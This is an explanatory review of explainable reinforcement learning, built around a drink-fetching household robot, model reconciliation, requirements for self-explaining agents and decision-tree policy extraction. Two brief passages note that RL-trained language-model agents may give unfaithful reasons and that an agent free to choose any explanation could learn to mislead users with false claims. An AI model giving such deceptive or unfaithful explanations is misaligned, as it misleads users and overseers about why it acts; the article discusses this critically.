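# What autonomous reinforcement learning agents must provide to explain themselves to people

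## What does it mean for a learning agent to explain itself?

Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of how a program or robot that learns by trial and error can explain its behaviour to people. Researchers call such a program or robot an agent. It takes a series of actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards for the results, and learns to favour the actions that earned more reward. It usually stores what it learns in the weights of a neural network, which its users and, in most cases, its makers cannot interpret.

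In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, the roboticists Sakai and Nagai (2021) illustrate the problem with a household robot. A user asks for a cold fizzy drink, and the robot heads for the pantry, where nothing is cold, instead of the refrigerator. If the user asks what it is doing, the robot can say that it is fetching a fizzy drink from the pantry. If the user asks how that will produce a cold drink, it can say that it will pour the drink into a cup and add ice. If the user asks why, Sakai and Nagai offer two answers: "Your younger brother drank it this morning", or that the user will then have a cold drink when heading out later. They argue that users will distrust a robot that cannot answer such questions, but that a robot that recited everything behind its choice would overwhelm them.

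### What the robot has learned

At any moment the robot is in a state, a description of the situation that includes where it stands, what the user asked for, and whether its camera detected someone taking the last can from the refrigerator. It picks an action, such as walking to the pantry. The environment then moves to a new state and the robot receives a reward. Suppose the designers set the reward at 10 for handing over a cold drink and at −1 for each walk between rooms.

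A Markov decision process (MDP) formally describes such a task. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard definition: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that assigns a probability to each possible next state, given the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may name one action or assign probabilities to several. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards usually counting slightly less than earlier ones.

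Many agents get there by estimating Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows its policy afterwards. In Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, the agent corrects its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there. The discount factor γ shrinks future reward, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the robot currently values the walk to the pantry at 4, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. It makes the walk, receives −1, and reaches a state whose best action is worth 8. The value calculated from this trip is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, so the estimate moves half the distance, to 5.1. More trips bring it to 6.2. The estimate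 for walking to an empty refrigerator first and then to the pantry settles at −1 + 0.9 × 6.2, or about 4.6. The robot goes straight to the pantry because 6.2 is more than 4.6.

A robot with a camera encounters too many states to list in a table of Q-values. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that approximates the Q-values or the policy, so a value such as 6.2 is computed from many weights together.

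The algorithm just described is model-free. It learns from many trials that going to the refrigerator has low value after someone has taken the last can, but it stores only that value and doesn't predict that the shelf will be empty. A model-based agent derives its policy from the transition and reward functions. If it learns the transitions from its own experience, it has a world model, which predicts what state will follow an action. It could predict, for example, that it will find no can in the refrigerator and will have to go on to the pantry. Sakai and Nagai confine their survey to model-based agents, since a person can in principle follow a chain of predicted events. The restriction makes sense, although a world model's states may be as opaque as any other network's.

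Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, including those that work as agents. The state is the text so far, including any files or search results the model has received. The action is the next piece of text or a tool call. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. These agents produce fluent reasons on request, but the reasons may not be faithful, meaning that they may not match what produced the action.

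### What counts as an explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and adopts from them the definition of an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Such a question presupposes a fact, and the explanation accounts for that fact. For example, "Why did you go to the pantry?" presupposes that the robot went there. Usually the question also implies an alternative, in this case going to the refrigerator, and contrastive methods explain why the robot did one rather than the other.

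Miller ranks what-, how- and why-questions by the reasoning they require. Answering a what-question requires inferring unobserved events from observed ones. Answering a how-question requires working out which causes, if removed, would have prevented the event. Why-questions are the hardest because they also require imagining events that never took place. Sakai and Nagai point out that what-questions seldom come up in conversation between people, who share a type of body and much background knowledge. A robot shares neither with its user, so it may have to explain what it is doing before its reasons make sense.

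Some philosophers tie explanation less closely to "why". *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) traces Miller's kind of definition to Bas van Fraassen and presents two others alongside it. For Roger Schank, an explanation deals with an anomaly, a situation that does not fit a person's internal model of the world. For Peter Achinstein, it is an act of communication that gives the recipient the knowledge they requested, in whatever form. If a network scores two pictures as similar, for example, showing someone the pictures may be explanation enough. The pantry case satisfies all three accounts, but Achinstein's best accommodates the plain answers about cups and ice, which are often all a user needs.

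A person who asks "why?" may want to know the process that led to something ("how come?") or its purpose ("what for?"), a distinction Miller attributes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Planets are round because of physics and not for any purpose, whereas somebody designed ball bearings to be round so that they would roll. Bij de Weg (2018), in the blog post *Why it happens*, adds that "how come?" concerns something earlier and "what for?" something later. He puts up his umbrella because it has started to rain, and in order to stay dry.

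Sakai and Nagai label the answer about the younger brother a "how come" and the answer about heading out later a "what for". The first label fits only loosely. Dennett's "how come" is an explanation that leaves out purpose, and for a trained robot it would describe camera pixels, network weights and thousands of practice trips. The brother taking something from the refrigerator is more like the rain, an event outside the robot that gives it a reason to act.

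Lombrozo's *The structure and function of explanations* (2006) reviews psychological work on explanations that appeal to purpose. Young children accept that pens are for writing and also that mountains are for climbing. Adults are more selective. In experiments Lombrozo ran with Susan Carey, adults accepted a purpose as an explanation only where the function had helped to bring the thing about, whether through design or natural selection. The robot's learned behaviour meets this condition, unlike the planet's motion, because the results of earlier trips shaped its present choice through reward. But only results that affected the reward can be cited as purposes. If the designers rewarded only a prompt cold drink, then "so that you can have one when you head out later" is a false explanation.

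The word "explanation" covers both an activity and its result. Lombrozo, in *The Instrumental Value of Explanations* (2011), distinguishes the process of explaining from its products. Miller divides the process further into the cognitive work of finding an event's causes and selecting a few of them, and the social work of conveying them to someone. He insists that extracting and displaying a causal chain is attribution, which is often the easy part, and that a lay user cannot be expected to make sense of the chain alone. Sakai and Nagai likewise describe explaining as a loop in which the robot estimates what the user believes, offers an explanation, and estimates again.

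### What the user wants to know

According to the psychologist Bertram Malle, whose account is adopted by Miller and by Sakai and Nagai, people seek everyday explanations for two reasons. They want to find meaning by resolving a contradiction among their beliefs, and they want to manage their dealings with others by building a shared understanding or changing what someone believes, feels or does. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) restates the first reason as wanting to know why a model is not doing what its user expects. This is what happens in the pantry case. The user believes there is a cold can in the refrigerator, so the robot's route makes no sense to them, and one sentence about the brother resolves the contradiction.

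The sentence also helps the user predict what the robot will do later. Lombrozo describes an experiment by Bob Rehder in which participants judged whether a property of one member of an invented category would also hold for another. Without an explanation, they went by overall similarity. When Rehder told them which feature caused the property, similarity hardly mattered, and they expected the property in anything that shared that feature. Similarly, a user who hears that the can was missing can work out that the robot will go to the refrigerator once someone restocks it.

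Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, warn that people credit robots with beliefs and intentions, and that a user who gets no explanation of a robot's behaviour makes one up. That explanation may well be about what the robot believes or wants. Korman and Malle (2016), in *Grasping for Traits or Reasons?*, describe a consensus outside social psychology that people explain behaviour mostly by mental states, but caution that the research behind it dealt with ordinary behaviour and not with actions that violate expectations, as the walk to the pantry does. Trying to explain something also pushes people towards neat patterns. When Joseph Williams and Lombrozo had participants study two kinds of imaginary robot, those prompted to explain the categories were more likely to discover the subtle rule that fitted every case. Where no such rule existed, the same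 prompt slowed learning down. Trying to explain an agent with irregular habits may therefore make it harder for a user to learn how the agent behaves.

The most natural answer for a reinforcement learning agent is that it went to the pantry because that action maximised expected reward. This is true, at least by its own estimates, if the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. But it would have been equally true if the robot had gone to the refrigerator or stood still, so it does not explain why the robot chose the pantry. It also does not correct the user's mistaken belief about the can or help the user predict the next trip. Adding the figures, 6.2 against 4.6, shows how much better the pantry was, but not that the difference is the reward the robot would lose by making a detour to an empty shelf. The answer is closer to what Rosenfeld and Richardson call a justification,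 which gives people a reason to accept a decision but need not be connected to how the system reached it.

Sakai and Nagai slightly overstate the case when they write that work on making policies transparent leaves an agent able to explain only that an action should maximise cumulative reward. They cite a method by Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues that splits the Q-value by source of reward, so a robot could report how much the cold drink added to the 6.2 and how much walking subtracted. This gives the user part of a "what for" but does not mention the refrigerator. To choose the sentence about the brother, the robot must have a concept of something like an empty refrigerator and must also estimate that the user believes the refrigerator is full. Such considerations lead Sakai and Nagai to their four requirements for an explainable robot.

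### Debugging and partnership

Sakai and Nagai sharply distinguish this kind of explanation from most work on explainable AI, which deals largely with classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. That work identifies what in the input led to the output, such as stripes for a zebra or joint pain for a diagnosis of influenza. They consider this information useful only to the experts who debug the model, whereas a robot's partner wants to know how it arrived at a course of action. Anjomshoae and colleagues similarly distinguish data-driven explanation, which shows how black-box models work, from goal-driven explanation, in which an agent explains its behaviour to a lay user. Of the 62 papers on agents and robots that they reviewed, 28 gave transparency as a motive and only three gave debugging.

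The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the selection criteria would have excluded most research for developers. The reviewers left out work on interpreting machine learning models and included only papers in which an agent deliberately communicates an explanation.

The history of the field offers better support for the distinction. Rosenfeld and Richardson observe that the earliest agent explanations were raw traces of the program's reasoning, produced with only the system's designer in mind, and they consider such traces best suited to debugging. Miller argues that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay user. Yet users sometimes need what developers need. *Knowledge-Level Explanation*, a section of an AI textbook, gives the example of doctors who are legally responsible for a treatment that a system recommends. They must be able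 to check the diagnosis, and the features that show them how the system reached it are also used to debug its knowledge base.

Part of the trouble is that contrasting a classifier explained to a developer with an agent explained to a partner conflates what needs explaining with who is asking. Developers and partners each ask for explanations of both classifiers and agents.

| Who asks | About a single output | About a course of action |
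|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which parts of the image led to "zebra"? | Did the robot pass the refrigerator because its camera misread the shelf, because its world model is wrong, or because walking costs too little? |
| User | Why influenza, when all I have is a scraped knee? | Why the pantry, when there is a can in the refrigerator? |

Sakai and Nagai give the example of an influenza diagnosis explained by citing a scraped knee. They say no rational adult would accept this explanation, even if the knee really was an important basis for the model's judgement, and they conclude that explanations of this type do not serve ordinary people. But an accurate explanation that sounds absurd is very valuable to a developer, and the patient also has good reason to want it, since it gives them grounds to ignore the diagnosis.

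A list of influential pixels gives the developer of the drink-fetching robot little help if the fault lies three steps later in the plan. Developers need explanations of courses of action as much as users do, but the two groups differ in the language they can follow and in what they can do with the answer. A user can revise a belief, reword the request or stop the robot, while a developer can change the reward, the sensors or the training. The user's explanation therefore has to start from what the user thinks is in the refrigerator, and the developer's has to identify the part of the agent that needs repair.

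## What must an agent have before it can explain itself to a person?

Sakai and Nagai derive their four requirements from a simple model of planning. An agent has a decision space, which, like an MDP, describes the task by its states, actions and transitions, with costs in place of rewards. A planner is a procedure that takes a decision space and a constraint and returns a policy. The constraint sets the standard the policy has to meet, for example that it should deliver the drink as cheaply as possible. If P_A is the agent's planner, M_A its decision space, τ_A its constraint and π_A its policy, then

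P_A(M_A, τ_A) → π_A

Sakai and Nagai assume that people plan in the same way as the agent, using a planner P_U, a decision space M_U and a constraint τ_U. The user arrives at π_U, the policy they expect the robot to follow. In the pantry case, the robot and the user both want a cold drink delivered with little fuss. They differ only about what is in the kitchen, so the mismatch is between M_A and M_U.

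### When a question arises

On this account, a user asks "why the pantry?" or "why not the refrigerator?" because π_U differs from what the robot is doing. The robot cannot observe π_U. It has to run an estimate of the user's planner on M̂_U, its estimate of the user's decision space, and see what policy results. It owes the user an explanation when that estimated policy, π̂_U, differs from its own:

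π̂_U ≠ π_A

Working from estimates leads to two kinds of mistake. If M̂_U wrongly indicates that the user knows the refrigerator is empty, the robot predicts no surprise and explains nothing to a puzzled user. If M̂_U wrongly indicates that the user expects the refrigerator to be full, the robot explains something the user already knows.

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) gives some support for surprise as a trigger for explanations, although its home robots do not learn by reinforcement. Their programs store explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The paper concludes from a study that such a robot should explain itself in surprising situations by giving the beliefs and intentions behind its action. It presents a program that models which actions a user expects to follow one another. When the robot adopts a new plan, the program marks the actions that need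 explaining and explains each one just before the robot performs it. The program can also model users separately, since the person who ordered a clean kitchen knows why the robot is heading there and a housemate may not.

People may want an explanation even when nothing has surprised them. A newcomer may have no expectation at all, which fits the formula if having no expected policy counts as a mismatch. But a doctor who is responsible for a treatment may want the reasons for a diagnosis they fully expected. The formula does not cover this case, so an agent also has to explain itself when someone asks.

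A mismatch does not always call for an explanation, because the robot can change its behaviour instead. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls a plan explicable if it also makes sense in the human's model, and notes that a robot may have to accept a less efficient plan to make it explicable. The drink robot, for example, could open the refrigerator in front of the user before turning to the pantry. Sakai and Nagai think the right balance depends on the application. A rescue team at a disaster may have no time for explanations, whereas a household usually does.

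If the robot keeps its plan, its designers can still choose what to reveal. Many explainable reinforcement learning methods show π_A, while a developer who is debugging wants to see P_A. Sakai and Nagai instead choose to correct M_U.

### The missing information

Let ε stand for the content of the explanation. The agent has to find an ε for which

P̂_U(M̂_U + ε, τ̂_U) → π_A

A user who adds the explanation ε to what they already believe should be able to work out the robot's policy, π_A. The explanation cannot simply be π_A itself, because reciting the plan ("pantry, cup, ice") would not change the belief that made the plan look odd.

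Sakai and Nagai take this formulation from planning research, where Chakraborti and colleagues called it the model reconciliation problem. Its inputs are the robot's and the human's models of the task, and a plan that is lowest-cost in the robot's model. The solution is a set of changes to the human's model, each of which makes it match the robot's on one point. That point may be a fact about the starting situation, a goal, or the precondition, effect or cost of an action.

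To say how good such a set of changes is, they compare two costs within the human's model M. C(π_A, M) is the cost of the robot's plan, which is infinite if the plan would fail there, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan. A set of changes counts as an explanation if it reduces the gap

C(π_A, M) − C*(M)

and it is complete if the gap falls to zero, so that no alternative looks better to the user. The minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of changes that achieves this.

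An invented version of the drink example shows how the definition works. In the robot's model, the refrigerator is empty, the pantry has warm drinks, the freezer has ice, and the pantry light has failed. The user believes the refrigerator holds a cold drink, there is no ice, and the pantry light works. Fetching a drink from the refrigerator would have a plan cost of 4, compared with 7 for using the pantry drinks with ice and 30 for going to the shop.

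| What the robot tells the user | Refrigerator | Pantry and ice | Shop | What the user then expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | impossible | 30 | Refrigerator |
| The refrigerator is empty | impossible | impossible | 30 | Shop |
| There is ice | 4 | 7 | 30 | Refrigerator |
| The refrigerator is empty and there is ice | impossible | 7 | 30 | Pantry and ice |
| The same, and the pantry light has failed | impossible | 7 | 30 | Pantry and ice |

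A user who hears only that the refrigerator is empty will expect the robot to leave for the shop. The gap stays infinite because, in the user's model, a trip to the pantry still cannot produce a cold drink. A user who hears only about the ice can see that the robot's plan would work, and the gap shrinks to 7 − 4 = 3. This meets the definition of an explanation, but it is incomplete because the user will wonder why the robot doesn't take the can they believe is in the refrigerator. With both facts, the gap is zero. The remark about the light is true, new to the user and related to the pantry, but the minimally complete explanation leaves it out because it changes no cost.

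The example also shows that "how" and "why" are harder to separate than in Sakai and Nagai's original scenario, where the ice is the answer to "how" and the missing can is the answer to "why". A user with these beliefs needs both answers for either to be useful.

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate their definition with Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. Fetch's best plan for moving a block is to pick it up, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. Someone who thinks that Fetch can just drive off will see the tuck as a wasted step until they are told that driving requires a tucked arm. They don't also need to be told that the torso has to be low, or that tucking the arm lowers it.

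That makes the explanation fragile. If the person later learns only that the torso must be low, they will expect a separate crouch and the plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it, and monotonic explanations are often longer. The robot could list every difference between the two models, which is easy to compute and can't be undone by later corrections, but may take a very long time to listen to. It could correct only the person's beliefs about the actions in its plan, which is short but can miss the belief that makes some other plan look better. Their program finds the minimally complete explanation by starting from the person's model and searching through possible corrections until the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model.

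Their definition requires every change to agree with the robot's own model, a condition that deserves more attention than it usually gets. Without it, a lie would work as well as the truth, since "the refrigerator door is jammed" rules out the refrigerator as effectively as "the refrigerator is empty". Sakai and Nagai's equation omits the condition, although they discuss untrue explanations as an ethical problem for later research. An agent that searched for any ε satisfying the equation could learn to mislead people.

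### Reading the requirements off the equation

The agent builds ε out of pieces of M_A, so it needs **a decision space that people can interpret**. A robot with no internal representation of ice cannot tell anyone that ice is present. Sakai and Nagai define a decision space as interpretable to a user if the user's planner can derive some policy from it without an error. This test is too lenient, because a space of familiar objects that behave in impossible ways could pass it. They make up for this in the surrounding text by saying that the states and actions should be natural to people and that the transitions should obey conventions such as the laws of physics. They also want the robot to learn this space, since no one can write down rules for every situation a household robot will encounter.

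The equation also contains M̂_U and P̂_U, so the agent needs **a model of the user**. Without one, it cannot tell which facts in M_A are new to the user. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) likewise require any planning agent that works with people to take into account their mental model as well as its own model of the world. Sakai and Nagai give the example of a locked front door. Most people need only hear "open the door", but a toddler whose parents have always opened it may not know that it takes a key. The toddler needs to be told to put the key in the keyhole, turn it to the left and pull.

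Usually many different values of ε satisfy the equation, as the last two rows of the table do, so the agent needs **a way to select the information that matters**. Sakai and Nagai draw on cognitive science for measures such as likeliness, which is how probable the explanation makes the event, and loveliness, which is the set of qualities that make an explanation attractive. People prefer explanations that assume few causes, and they tend to favour those with a narrow latent scope, meaning that they predict few effects that nobody has observed. If a burglar had taken the can, there might also be a broken lock that nobody has checked, so the brother seems the better explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues count corrections, which captures only the preference for simplicity, but they point out that a designer could give some corrections more weight than others.

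A generally good explanation may still fail a particular person. Sakai and Nagai list three reasons: people have different decision spaces, they plan differently, and they differ in how accurately they absorb what they hear. The last of these leads to the need for **a suitable presentation**. Until now ε has been a piece of data inside the robot. The robot has to encode it in words, pictures or gestures, and the user has to decode it, so the full equation is

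P̂_U(M̂_U + dec(enc(ε)), τ̂_U) → π_A

Suppose the robot says "it's empty" and the user thinks "it" refers to the ice tray. The user already believed there was no ice, so they learn nothing and still expect the robot to go to the refrigerator. The robot chose the right ε, but its sentence didn't convey it. To avoid this, the robot has to use the user model a second time, to predict how this user will interpret a given sentence.

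### How well the assumptions hold

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the human can plan as well as the robot and, given the right facts, will always find an optimal plan. Real users sometimes fail to do this. Someone may know that there are warm drinks in the pantry and ice in the freezer but never think of combining them, so the robot has to supply the inference as well as the facts. Sakai and Nagai can accommodate this user because their equation includes an estimate of the user's own planner, which need not be optimal. But they concede that this planner is very difficult to estimate comprehensively. The estimate depends on how large a decision space the person can keep in mind, what they can observe and what else is influencing them, and these factors are entangled. The definition can therefore cover imperfect planners, but only with a user model that is harder to build.

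People may also want less than a complete explanation. Sakai and Nagai note that people are sometimes satisfied to know that an agent will reach its goal and sometimes want to know the exact route. A thirsty user who learns that there is ice may be content to wait, even though the gap in their model is still 3.

Another assumption is that the robot and the user have the same abilities. This is not true of Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm before crossing a room, while a person does not. Sakai and Nagai reply that π_U can stand for what the user expects of the robot, as it does here, instead of what the user would do in its place, and the equations stay the same. They admit that this expectation is harder to estimate. A robot that assumes its user would behave much as it does has a starting point for M̂_U, but it has no such starting point for what the user imagines about motors and joints.

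The most serious assumption for learning agents is that the agent and the person use the same states. Chakraborti and colleagues write both models in PDDL, a standard planning notation, and assume the human's model is known, though later researchers have relaxed this assumption. In *Estimation of User's World Model Using Graph2vec*, Sakai and Nagai (2023) assume that the robot and the user have the same state space and disagree only about which states are connected. They argue that designers build robots to behave as people want and that the robot and user share a final objective, so disagreements typically arise because they are aware of different things in their surroundings.

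This is a reasonable defence of treating the goals as shared, but it does not show that the states are shared. The expression M̂_U + ε makes sense only if M̂_U could contain ε, and it could not contain a pattern of activity in a neural network. Planning researchers could assume a common vocabulary because people had written the models. An agent trained from camera images first has to acquire one, which is why everything else on Sakai and Nagai's list depends on an interpretable decision space.

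The appeal to shared goals is also weak in reinforcement learning, where designers often fail to put what they want into the reward. Suppose they set the penalty for walking so low that the robot tours the house before fetching the drink. To make sense of the tour, the user needs to know that the robot loses almost nothing by walking, and no fact about the kitchen will explain that. Chakraborti and colleagues' version handles this better, since an explanation can also correct the user's beliefs about goals and action costs, such as this penalty.

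Finally, both formulations assume the agent is right. If the robot's camera misread the shelf and there is a can in the refrigerator after all, a complete and concise explanation will lead the user to give up a true belief. Chakraborti and colleagues allow the human to reject the correction and negotiate, which may change the robot's model. Sakai and Nagai also recognise that the robot could revise M_A, but they don't pursue that option. This omission is significant because they also report that people commonly believe that robots do not lie and that what robots know is always correct, and a user who believes this is unlikely to check the refrigerator.

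### Rival lists

Other researchers have drawn up different requirements. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, had in mind a robot that carries out a military mission with little or no interaction and then answers a supervisor's questions at a debriefing. They require four abilities of it:

- explaining the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered and what it expected from each
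- reporting the actions it carried out, in more or less detail as the listener needs
- explaining how events departed from the plan and how it adapted
- communicating all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

To support these abilities, Langley and colleagues propose that the agent have a representation of its task and choices that is suited to explanation, an episodic memory that records what it considered and did, and a way to retrieve the records it needs to answer a question.

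The demand for familiar terms matches Sakai and Nagai's interpretable decision space and part of their requirement about presentation. Their list does not include memory. Yet a user may well ask in the evening why the robot went to the pantry that morning, and by then someone may have restocked the refrigerator. An agent that knows only the kitchen's present state would have to reconstruct its reasons and could easily get them wrong. Sakai and Nagai also say little about plans that go wrong halfway. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) still lists how an agent should explain a change of plan, or an event that its model did not include, among the open questions.

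By contrast, Langley and colleagues do not require the agent to estimate what the listener believes. Their supervisor can ask follow-up questions, so the agent can start with a summary and add detail on request. This works well in a debriefing when there is time. In a kitchen, where the user may ask one question and leave, the robot has to guess correctly the first time. The two lists are best combined, because a household robot also needs a memory, and a debriefed robot would waste less of its supervisor's time if it kept track of what the supervisor had already heard.

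Mark Neerincx and colleagues divide explanation into three phases, which Sakai and Nagai mention as an alternative to part of their own scheme. The agent generates an explanation and communicates it in a form the user can easily take in, and then the user receives it. The three phases describe generation in much less detail than Sakai and Nagai's scheme, too little for a developer to build an agent from, but they treat reception as a separate phase. Sakai and Nagai include the dec function in their equation and describe explanation as a loop, but their four requirements do not include checking whether the user has understood. They probably should, because the agent's estimate of M_U will soon be out of date if nobody compares it with what the user understood.

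Saulières compiles the needs of the research field from earlier surveys, rather than the requirements for a single agent. His survey also sorts more than 250 papers by what each method explains (a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action) and how. Some of his categories correspond to Sakai and Nagai's requirements. Methods that make the MDP readable provide an interpretable decision space, and policy summaries select what to show. But he doesn't classify methods by who receives the explanation, which accurately reflects a literature mostly about what can be extracted from an agent. Saulières also found no agreement among earlier surveys on how to classify the methods, so Sakai and Nagai's list is one proposal among several. Standards bodies have produced others, including IEEE 7001, which sets levels of transparency for different groups of people.

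### From separate parts to a whole system

In their 2021 survey, Sakai and Nagai checked 25 existing works against the four requirements.

| Requirement | Works that addressed it | What was still missing, according to Sakai and Nagai |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable decision space | 6 | A method that works in any environment without human help |
| Model of the user | 4 | A model that estimates a person's internal state well |
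| Selection of information | 8 | A practical way to find essential steps that make little difference to action values (their own earlier method found them, but its computational complexity and settings remained a problem) |
| Presentation | 7 | A practical way to adapt the form of the explanation to the user |

Four works addressed two requirements each, and none addressed more. Another four fitted none of the categories, including Juozapaitis and colleagues' method of splitting Q-values. The table is a useful baseline, but its counts need careful interpretation because Sakai and Nagai chose and classified the works themselves, and one of the 25 was their own. A tick also means only that a work is relevant to a requirement, not that it meets the requirement.

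Four of the 25 works addressed two requirements, and all four included the selection of information. One paired it with an interpretable decision space, two with a model of the user and one with presentation. None of the 25 had both an interpretable decision space and a model of the user, but selection as the equation defines it needs both, because it means finding what M_A contains and M̂_U lacks. The methods that selected information in 2021 were therefore doing something easier. Most of them picked out states in which the choice of action made a large difference to the expected reward, which can be done without knowing anything about the user. Such a method would give the same explanation to someone who had just looked in the refrigerator as to someone who had not.

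Two years later, the same group implemented an algorithm that combines all four elements. In *Implementation and Evaluation of Algorithms for Realizing Explainable Autonomous Robots* (*IEEE Access*, 2023), Sakai, Nagai and Abe observe that researchers had so far studied the elements independently. They tested the algorithm in a large experiment with human participants and report that it generated explanations people found acceptable.

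*Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera, 2024) reviews 22 studies and describes how the system works. The system compares the robot's world model with an estimate of the user's, as the equation prescribes, presents a causal explanation visually and responds to questions. It ran only in simulation and did not produce its explanations in real time. Using only simulation was normal for the field, since only four of the 22 studies used a physical robot, but eleven did explain in real time. The system received the review's highest quality score, 9.5 out of 10, on a checklist that included clear aims, rigorous analysis and whether the researchers evaluated the explanations.

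The 2023 system shows that one program can contain all four parts. Acceptability is a modest test of whether the parts work, because people may accept an explanation that is wrong or teaches them nothing. In 2017, Langley and colleagues suggested a more demanding test of whether people can predict what the agent will do in new situations after hearing its explanations.

Baier and colleagues write that model reconciliation remains relevant to reinforcement learning, but that researchers have done very little work to carry it over from planning.

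## How can an agent's decisions be put in terms a person understands?

Sakai and Nagai's first requirement is a decision space that people can interpret, which they want the robot to learn for itself. A robot trained on camera images turns pixels into motor commands, and its network may not represent refrigerators, cans or ice in a form a person could identify.

Most researchers have worked on the narrower problem of explaining an agent's policy, which only pairs states with actions. A decision space also includes each action's consequences and drawbacks. Saulières's survey of papers up to 2024 shows this focus on policies.

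| What the method makes readable | Readable from the start | Converted afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | 54 works | 34 works | 88 works |
| The MDP | 33 works | 16 works | 49 works |

Saulières lists another 29 works on summarising policies and 10 on visual tools for inspecting them. The work on MDPs comes closest to what Sakai and Nagai ask for, but there is less of it than the table suggests. In 18 of the 33 works whose MDP is readable from the start, explanation was not the main aim. The 16 conversions change only the states, not the transitions or rewards.

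### Trees, rules and programs

*MAVIPER* (2022), a paper on policies for teams of agents, describes a decision tree as a model that divides up the possible states one feature at a time. Each internal node tests a feature, and each leaf gives an action. An invented tree for the drink robot might look like this:

```
Is there a cold can in the refrigerator?
    yes: go to the refrigerator
    no:  Is there a drink in the pantry?
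             no:  go to the shop
             yes: Is there ice in the freezer?
                      yes: go to the pantry
                      no:  go to the shop
```

A person reads the questions from the top. The brother has taken the last can, so the first answer is no. There is a drink in the pantry and ice in the freezer, so the next two answers are yes and the robot goes to the pantry. The reader can also see which fact would have led the robot to go to the refrigerator instead.

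But the tree does not show that ice will make a warm drink cold. A user who didn't know this could predict the trip to the pantry without understanding the reason for it. Every method that makes only the policy readable has this limitation.

Trees learned from data are less tidy. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) derived some for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that must land softly between two flags. Its state is eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for the angle, one for the rate of rotation, and one for each leg to show whether it is touching the ground. The craft can fire its left, main or right engine, or do nothing. In one example, it is falling with a vertical velocity of −0.580 and rotating at a rate of −0.050.

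| Step | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the vertical velocity at most −0.05? | Yes |
| 2 | Is the rotation rate at most 0.02? | Yes |
| 3 | Is the vertical velocity at most −0.1? | Yes: fire the main engine |

The third test makes the first redundant on this path, so a reader can shorten the path to one rule: the agent fires the main engine if the craft is falling at 0.1 or faster and its rotation rate is no more than 0.02.

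Other researchers write policies directly as rules of this kind. Of the 12 such works in Saulières's survey, eight use first-order logic, which can state a rule about any object of a given type, and four use fuzzy rules, in which a state can meet a condition to some degree. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, express policies in a small programming language, so that people can read them and symbolic tools can verify them. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a program that behaved as much like the network as possible.

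Verma and colleagues also found that their programs could drive more smoothly than neural policies and generalised better to unfamiliar environments. *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* re-examined this racing benchmark and two others, and traced much of the apparent advantage to uncontrolled differences between the experiments. With a few changes to their training, neural policies generalised as well as the programs or better. The main argument for programs is therefore that they can be read and checked.

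Training a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning is awkward. A neural network learns through many small adjustments that each change its output slightly, whereas a tree's yes/no test either flips or stays the same. Silva and colleagues, whose method Saulières describes, train a tree with graded tests and convert them into yes/no tests at the end. In their user study, people found the results more interpretable than a neural network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) changes the task instead. It gives the agent extra actions that each reveal whether a feature is above or below a cut-off, and makes it choose its real actions using only those answers. A neural network can learn this enlarged task, and the policy it learns amounts to a decision tree.

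### Training a tree to imitate a network

The alternative is to train a neural policy in the usual way and then fit a surrogate, a readable model that imitates it. Decision trees are the most common kind, with 17 works in Saulières's survey. The best known of these methods is VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It treats the trained network as a teacher and the tree as a student, and repeats the following steps:

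1. Run the task and record the states that come up. In the first round the teacher controls the agent, and in later rounds the newest tree does.
2. Label each state with the action the teacher would take there, and add it to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training sample from all the examples, giving each state s the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a). Here V(s) is the teacher's expected return from that state, and min Q(s, a) is the value of the worst available action.
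4. Fit a tree to the sample with CART, a standard algorithm that looks for the tests that best separate the actions.

After a set number of rounds, VIPER returns the tree that performed best.

Putting the student in control matters because an imperfect tree makes mistakes that lead to states the teacher would never have reached. Examples from only the teacher's own runs would give the tree no guidance in those states. The first two steps come from an earlier algorithm called DAgger, and the weighting is VIPER's addition. Suppose the drink robot has two actions, worth 6.2 and 4.6. The state's weight is the difference, 1.6, which is low because even the wrong choice does little harm. At the top of a staircase, where the right step is worth 6 and the wrong one −10, the weight is 16. The sample will include the staircase ten times as often, so the tree uses more of its limited number of tests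 to get the staircase right.
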